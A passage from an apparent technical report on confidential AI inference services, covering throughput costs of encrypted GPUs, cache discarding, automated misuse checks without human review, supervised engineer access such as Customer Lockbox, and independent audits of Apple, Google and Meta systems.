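| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | Llama2 7B on vLLM, various batch and prompt sizes | 4.4–7.5% less throughput |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | One H100 | Several models, swapped in and out | 31–41% less throughput |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests a second | 15.0% less throughput, 21.8% longer wait for the first token |
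| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests a second | 17.5% less throughput, 27.8% longer wait for the first token |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B on unmodified SGLang, 16–64 requests at once | 34–39% less throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 1,024 tokens in and 2,048 out, 32 requests at once | About 3% less throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | The same, but 256 tokens out | 14.4% less throughput |
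| Verma and Drean | One or eight B300s | Gemma 4 31B and Kimi K2.6 | From about 1% more time per token with adapted software to over 100% with ordinary vLLM and few requests |
| NVIDIA | B300s | Qwen3.5-397B on adapted SGLang, 4–256 requests at once | 1.0–7.5% less throughput |

A provider that needs 500 servers in normal mode would need about 516 if it lost 3% of its throughput, 606 if it lost 17.5%, and 769 if it lost 35%. Software therefore affects the cost more than the encryption does. Meta serves its models with vLLM on H100s, so its costs depend heavily on how well its engineers have adapted vLLM.

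Average losses can also understate the slowdown users notice at busy times. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-30B-A3B reached its limit at 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode but could handle about 40 in normal mode. At 32 requests, the typical wait for a first token was 20.8 seconds in confidential mode and 2.9 seconds in normal mode, because only the confidential server had begun to queue requests. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 15–25% spare capacity on similar machines, then testing with real traffic patterns.

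### Rereading the conversation

The third cost comes from keeping no user state. Meta's model server discards its attention cache after each request, so WhatsApp sends the whole conversation again with every new message and the model reads it from the beginning. Suppose a conversation has ten turns and each adds 500 tokens. The model reads 500 tokens on the first turn, 1,000 on the second and 5,000 on the tenth:

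500 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 27,500 tokens

A server that kept the cache would process each token once, for a total of 5,000. Over n equal turns, a server that discards the cache after each turn processes (n + 1)/2 times as many tokens as one that keeps it, which is 5.5 times as many for ten turns and 20.5 times as many for 40.

The total bill rises by less than that ratio, because a model processes a prompt's tokens in parallel but generates its reply one token at a time. Keeping the cache would take up server memory until the user's next message. For the 80-layer model described earlier, 5,000 tokens occupy 1.6 GB. Moving an idle cache to main memory is less attractive in confidential mode, where Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB per second on the encrypted link. They advise keeping caches on the graphics processor.

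The rereading comes from discarding the cache, not from removing shells. A server without a shell could keep the cache in protected memory until the next turn, and its operators still could not read it. Meta discards the cache so that an attacker who breaks in later finds no earlier conversations. A provider that found the rereading too expensive could keep each cache for, say, ten minutes and accept that an intruder might recover the conversations from that period.

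### Catching misuse without reading prompts

When no employee can read prompts, the provider also loses human judgment about how people use the model. On an ordinary service, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) might flag a conversation as possible fraud. A reviewer then reads it and decides whether the classifier was right, and engineers can use that decision to train the next version. Reviewers who sample unflagged conversations may find missed abuse or bad answers.

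Google and Meta run automatic checks inside the trust boundary instead. Google uses the AI Safety Modules that Anderson and colleagues describe. Meta loads an "integrity database" and thresholds for integrity checks into its front-end server, and records their digests in the public log. It also tries to prevent its staff from learning the results. The amount of data exchanged with a classifier could reveal the classifier's result, so Meta designed the system to hide that amount.

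An automated check can block a harmful reply without any employee learning of it, but the provider cannot easily find out whether the check was right. Suppose a service handles ten million requests a day, of which 100 are attempts at fraud. A classifier that catches 90% of the attempts and wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000 will raise about 10,090 flags, of which only 90 are correct. A reviewer who read 200 flagged conversations would find about two real cases and know that something was wrong with the classifier.

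On a sealed service, the provider might see only the total. If new slang doubled the false alarms, the total would double too, and the provider could mistake this for a wave of fraud. The ten attempts the classifier missed would not appear in any total. Without examples, engineers cannot recognize a kind of fraud that did not exist when they trained the classifier.

Engineers can write artificial examples, but only of the tricks they think of. Users can volunteer real examples, but these are more useful for finding excessive blocking than missed abuse. Someone whose harmless request was refused has a reason to complain and could attach WhatsApp's optional report, while a fraudster whose request succeeded has no reason to send anything.

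Anonymity also makes enforcement harder. Meta's servers check that a request comes from an authorized WhatsApp user without identifying the user, so they can refuse a request, but Meta cannot determine which account to ban. This is probably acceptable for a feature that summarizes a person's own messages, but it is a more serious problem for a general chatbot that might help someone plan an attack.

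### Asking permission to look

Supervised access builds on the policy and audit controls described earlier. An engineer gets temporary access after a second person approves it, and a log or recording shows what the engineer did. In stricter versions, the customer must also consent.

Microsoft sells a product of this kind, called Customer Lockbox, for its Azure cloud. Microsoft lists OpenAI among the supported services. According to Miller (2026), in *Azure Lockbox Helps Customers Control Data Access by Microsoft*, it is free to customers with an eligible support plan. A typical request goes as follows:

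1. A customer opens a support ticket, and a Microsoft engineer tries to solve the problem with standard tools and data that the service generates.
2. If that fails, the engineer requests temporary extra permissions. An automated system checks how much access the request covers and how the engineer signed in, and it may require a Microsoft manager's approval.
3. If the engineer needs the customer's data, Microsoft emails an approver whom the customer has designated. The approver can read the original ticket before deciding.
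4. If the approver agrees, the engineer gets access for the period stated in the request. If nobody answers within four days, the request expires.

The log entries that Microsoft describes cover the creation, approval, denial and expiry of requests. They record who approved the access but not what the engineer read. Google's comparable product works alongside a service that logs Google employees' actions, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Approval*.

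Microsoft engineers can skip Customer Lockbox, and access data without the customer's consent, in an emergency such as a major outage or when they investigate a security or abuse incident. The product also does not cover legal demands for data or an engineer who sees data by accident, for example while capturing network traffic to diagnose a fault. Microsoft says these emergencies are rare and most do not require customer data.

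Google may likewise approve a request automatically during an urgent outage, but it logs the approval. A customer can prevent this by requiring a signature from a key it manages and turning on a related product, Key Access Justifications. Google's staff then have to wait for the customer even if the service is down.

### Which services suit each approach

Supervised access is most valuable when a fault depends on what a user wrote. In the earlier example of 36 failures an hour, an engineer who could open one failing prompt might find the cause within minutes instead of after several releases. A business whose contract-review tool has been failing for a week may well prefer to let an engineer read one contract than wait longer for a fix. Supervised access also preserves evidence after a break-in and lets investigators recognize kinds of misuse that nobody anticipated.

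The first argument for full removal is that it is hard to get consent from everyone whose prompts an engineer might see. A model server may process dozens of people's requests at once, so an engineer who opens a debugger because one customer agreed could see the others' prompts too. A consumer service has no administrator who can agree on behalf of all its users, and it cannot ask each of them during an outage.

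Approval can also fail. Suppose a manager and a customer's administrator each wrongly approve 5% of malicious requests. If their mistakes were independent, one malicious request in 400 would get past both. But both people read the same ticket, so an attacker with stolen credentials and a convincing story would probably succeed more often. If the server has no shell, an attacker who deceives both approvers still can't get one, even during an overnight outage.

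Full removal therefore suits assistants that read people's messages, photos or health records, if the company has many interchangeable servers and enough engineers to build the replacement tools. It also suits business services in which many customers share each machine. Supervised access is better for a server dedicated to one business, especially if it runs a customized model, because one administrator can approve access to all the data on it. Supervised access may also be the only realistic choice for a small provider that cannot afford to build its own diagnostic system.

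A general-purpose chatbot is the hardest case because people confide in it and some may use it to cause serious harm. Its provider could seal the inference servers and allow supervised access only to a separate store of conversations that users choose to submit with a complaint. Engineers and reviewers would then have some real examples, but few from people with something to hide. The store would also need strong protection, as the leak at Together AI showed.

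## Checking a provider's claim of no operator access

A provider that claims its staff have no access has to show that no means of access exists anywhere in a large system. An outsider can disprove the claim by finding a working shell, but could also miss one by looking in the wrong place. How strongly a clean result supports the claim depends on what the outsider could examine and whether users' data goes only to machines that match what was examined.

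### Five kinds of evidence

Suppose a provider's next release secretly contains a remote shell and a line of code that copies prompts into a log. The table lists five kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest, and what each could reveal about the two additions.

| Evidence | Hidden shell | Hidden log | What users still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company statement | Nothing | Nothing | Everything |
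| Accountant's controls report | Perhaps a skipped approval, if release procedures are in scope | Very little, because accountants mainly test procedures | The software itself |
| Private code review | Probably, if the reviewers see that release | Probably, if logging is in scope | Later releases, and that production runs the reviewed code |
| Published binaries | Anyone can search for it | Researchers can send test prompts and watch the output | That production runs those binaries |
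| Attestation that the user's device checks, with published binaries | The provider has to log the release publicly, or devices will refuse it | The same | The hardware makers, the device's own software, and researchers to look in time |

A company statement is still useful if it is precise enough to disprove. Apple's rule explicitly covers outages, so a single emergency login would break it, whereas almost no incident would disprove a promise that "access is strictly controlled".

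Published binaries and device-checked attestation are the two strongest kinds of evidence, and each depends on the other. A provider that published binaries without device-checked attestation could release a clean image and run a different one. Google has done roughly the reverse, publishing digests without the programs they were computed from.

Private reviewers can still find things that are hard to find in binaries, because they read source code, design documents and internal settings. But their work goes out of date quickly. Trail of Bits finished its main review in February 2025, and if Meta produced one base image a week, it would have produced about 90 more by December 2026.

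Attestation describes how a machine started, so an assessor also needs to know what can change afterward. When Apple announced its system, Trail of Bits agreed in *PCC* (2024) with Apple's view that it is difficult to let outsiders see what cloud AI is doing as it runs. The firm had been publishing attacks on running machine-learning software since 2021, including one that swaps a model's weights as the model loads.

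### How the code reviews were done

In the Google review, the consultants spent 21 of their 100 person-days on the architecture, 20 on encryption and attestation, 44 on selected components and 15 on the public report. Anderson and colleagues describe reading all the code of the front-end server that receives users' requests. The review did not cover the AMD platform beneath that server or the phone apps that connect to it. The consultants checked crash handling by watching a shared screen and relying on Google's own tools. When they checked which internal services the system could contact, some links to the services' descriptions led to no match and others led to several, so they picked the most likely one.

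They reported 11 findings: three medium risk, four low risk and four informational. Google says an external auditor validated that its system design meets strict privacy and security guidelines. That is a fair description of the design review, but it doesn't mean the auditor tested the running machines.

The consultants also examined the procedure that Google was developing for future auditors. Its instructions did not explain how to recognize a genuine signing key, so a program endorsed with an attacker's key would have passed. One of the tools repeated whatever text it received, so it could have produced a convincing fake confirmation. Google says it has since fixed the tool.

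Trail of Bits had closer access to Meta's system, including its source code and deployed machines. Six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on the review in February 2025: two weeks on the design, six on the infrastructure and four on the code. They started Meta's virtual machines on altered host software to see what a dishonest administrator could do, and used automated tests to send malformed data across the boundary between the host and the virtual machines. They found no indication that Meta could read messages during processing or kept them afterward, but several of the flaws they found would have let an insider do so.

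They listed 28 issues. By August 2025, after two rounds of checks on Meta's repairs, these stood as follows:

| State of the repair | High severity | Medium | Low | Informational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Partial | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| All issues | 8 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

Two high-severity issues are only partly resolved. First, it is difficult to prove that a processor belongs to Meta and that nobody has tampered with it. Second, outsiders cannot compile Meta's source code into exactly the image that Meta runs, so reading the source cannot rule out an addition made during the build. Trail of Bits later wrote that Meta had patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model, but that sentence does not mention the two partial fixes.

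In one of the unresolved low-severity issues, the WhatsApp app on the phone could log sensitive data related to a request, which no control on the server would prevent. Meta replied that it relies on code review and on collecting as little data as possible.

Hess and colleagues did not review Meta's log filters or its protections for the host. A separate NCC Group team included logging and metrics in its 115-person-day review of the same service. Its report, *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025), lists 21 findings. Meta fixed 16, left one for planned work and accepted the risk of four. None of the five unfixed findings was rated above low. One of the fixed flaws would have let the host attach a network card to the confidential virtual machine, and private data could have left through that card. Trail of Bits did not list this flaw separately, which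 is a good reason to hire more than one firm.

This second team worked mainly from source code, with some tests in development environments. Bakos Lang and colleagues did not look closely at the risk of an insider slipping code into Meta's build process, although that is one of the likelier ways for a hidden shell to reach production. They suggested that Meta deposit its private model and prompts with a third party, who could later determine exactly what a server had been running.

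### What the accountants examined at Apple

The accounting firm Ernst & Young (EY) examined a narrower subject, Apple's controls over the "Private Cloud Compute Provisioning System" from May 1, 2025, to April 30, 2026. Provisioning is the process in which Apple checks a new server and issues the certificate that iPhones require. EY's opinion is dated June 25, 2026, and takes the form of a SOC 3, a short report on a company's internal controls.

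EY judged those controls against professional criteria for security, processing integrity and confidentiality, but not against the same framework's criteria for availability and privacy. It concluded that the controls were effective and gave "reasonable assurance" that Apple met its commitments. Accountants use that phrase for a high but not absolute level of confidence.

According to the report, members of three separate Apple teams must take part in provisioning before a server receives its certificate, and each server must pass five checks. Apple's software also compares the server's measurements with approved values in the transparency log. A server that arrived with an unlogged shell in its measured software should therefore fail this comparison.

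Some of Apple's servers are in buildings run by Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC, and EY did not examine those companies' physical security. EY also gave no opinion on the performance or integrity of Apple's AI services, or on Apple's wider cybersecurity program. Under EY's notice, only Apple, its enterprise customers and members of its Security Research Device Program may rely on the report.

Apple's management states that servers enter a Restricted Execution Mode before they process user data, and that this mode prevents anyone from running debugging or administrative commands. This is the report's most relevant statement about operator access, and it is one of the commitments Apple wrote for the report. EY's opinion refers to those commitments as a whole, but the report does not list individual tests, so it doesn't establish that anyone tried to run such a command on a live server. The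 report is therefore weak evidence about what staff can do to servers after they join the fleet, though it is good evidence about how they join.

### What researchers can learn from Apple's images

Apple's research tools allow a more direct test. Anyone with a suitable Mac and at least 16 GB of memory can download each release's software, check the transparency log for consistency, and start the release in Apple's simulated server, the Virtual Research Environment.

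To look for a hidden shell, a researcher could list every program in the image, compare the list with the trust cache, and try to start a program that is not in the cache. The researcher can learn a lot about production from the first two steps, because Apple says the software above the kernel runs identically there and on the simulated server. The third step is somewhat less informative, because it relies on the simulated server's adapted kernel to refuse the unapproved program.

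Hidden logging is harder to find by experiment. If a malicious release copied one prompt in a million, a researcher who sent 10,000 test prompts would have about a 1% chance of triggering it. Someone would have to find the code that selects which prompts to copy, and Apple publishes source code only for certain components. Comparing each release with the previous one would at least narrow the search.

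Drinor's discovery shows that the tools can expose a real weakness. According to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), a function meant to validate part of the server's configuration was empty in the published source code. The image had no operator shell, but the flaw still allowed someone to redirect operational data, so an assessor who searched only for shells would have missed it.

The tools cannot show the current settings of a live server, the condition of its hardware, or who can use Apple's signing keys. Attestation connects the downloaded image to the machine that receives a request, but it does not cover everything. Dittmar and colleagues had to send requests to the live service to discover that Apple's servers accepted a credential without a valid signature.

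Apple pays for some of the discoveries that would disprove its claims. It offers up to $100,000 for running unattested code from a privileged network position, and up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs arbitrary code with any permissions the attacker chooses. An unclaimed reward is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders don't know how many skilled people have tried.

### Promised access in 2026

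In November 2025 Google promised to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence from phones and servers and confirm that it included only approved programs that third parties could examine. It also promised to add Private AI Compute to its bug bounty program. It is unknown whether Google has done either.

Google has announced a persistent memory layer for the service in Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026), published on September 23. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*, describes it as a way to give assistants continuity across devices. The system that Anderson and colleagues reviewed never wrote user data to storage. Persistent memory has to survive between requests, so an assessor would need to know where Google keeps it, who controls the encryption keys and whether any repair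 procedure can reach it, none of which the 2025 review covers.

In June 2026, Apple promised to publish all the software for its Google Cloud servers, provide public research tools and give researchers access to live servers in research mode. It said an updated security guide and research program details would follow "later this year". As of December 5, it is unknown whether researchers have received any of this. Live access would be especially useful because researchers could try to start a shell on real hardware with the real kernel, but they would also have to establish how research mode differs from normal service.

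### Ten questions for an assessor

1. **Can staff open a shell or debugger on a server that is handling requests, even during an outage?** The complete production image would settle most of this, together with a failed attempt to start one on production hardware.
2. **Can anyone add software to a running server?** An outside tester should try to run an unapproved program.
3. **Does the user's device refuse a server with unlisted software?** A tester can present an altered server and see whether the device sends any data.
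4. **Can outsiders obtain every release?** The evidence is a set of files that match the public log, and a firm deadline for publishing them.
5. **Can outsiders rebuild those files from source?** Two unconnected groups should compile the code and get the same digest.
6. **What can leave in logs and metrics?** The assessor needs the full list of permitted fields, and a search of the output for marker phrases from test prompts.
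7. **What can leave after a crash?** An outsider should force the crashes and search every place that receives data.
8. **Which settings can change without changing the attestation?** The provider should list each one with its permitted values and show what live servers use.
9. **Has an outsider checked how hardware joins the fleet?** A useful report covers the hardware from manufacture to the issue of its certificate.
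10. **Does an independent review cover the current release?** The report should name the version, the dates and everything left out.

In the table, "testable" means outsiders can check the answer, "reviewed" means an independent firm examined at least part of it, and "stated" means the provider's word is the only evidence for it. The Apple column covers only servers with Apple's own chips. Most answers for Apple's Google Cloud servers will remain unknown until Apple provides the access it promised.

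| Question | Apple | Google | Meta | AWS Mantle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell or debugger | None (testable) | No shell on TPU machines (stated) | No SSH or console login (testable by eligible researchers) | No login tools (stated) |
| Added software | Blocked (testable, on an adapted kernel) | Unknown | Blocked (testable by eligible researchers) | Unknown |
| Device refuses unlisted software | Yes (testable) | No, Google's own systems check it (reviewed) | Yes (reviewed) | Unknown; AWS describes no such check |
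| Releases open to outsiders | Yes, within 90 days | Only digests in November 2025; unknown since | Yes, to eligible researchers, but not the model or its prompts | Unknown |
| Rebuilding from source | No | Unknown | Not fully in August 2025; unknown since | Unknown |
| Logs and metrics | Fixed fields (testable); live settings unknown | Redacted text (stated) | Filtered (reviewed in 2025) | Unknown |
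| Crash output | Unknown on live servers | No core dumps from three programs, but developers could read error output (reviewed) | Filtered stack traces (stated) | Unknown |
| Settings outside the attestation | Some exist; live values unknown | Unclear whether the public log covers all of them (reviewed) | Environment variables restricted (reviewed); full list unknown | Unknown |
| Hardware joining the fleet | Controls effective to April 30, 2026 (reviewed) | Unknown | Partly resolved in August 2025 (reviewed) | Unknown |
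| Review of the current release | Unknown, though researchers can inspect it once published | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The unknowns for AWS reflect how little it has published about Mantle and are not evidence that its operators have access. A large customer could ask AWS, under a confidentiality agreement, for the software image, the list of administrative commands and the crash settings. These might satisfy the customer's own assessors, but smaller customers would still have only AWS's statement unless AWS allowed the assessors' findings to be published.
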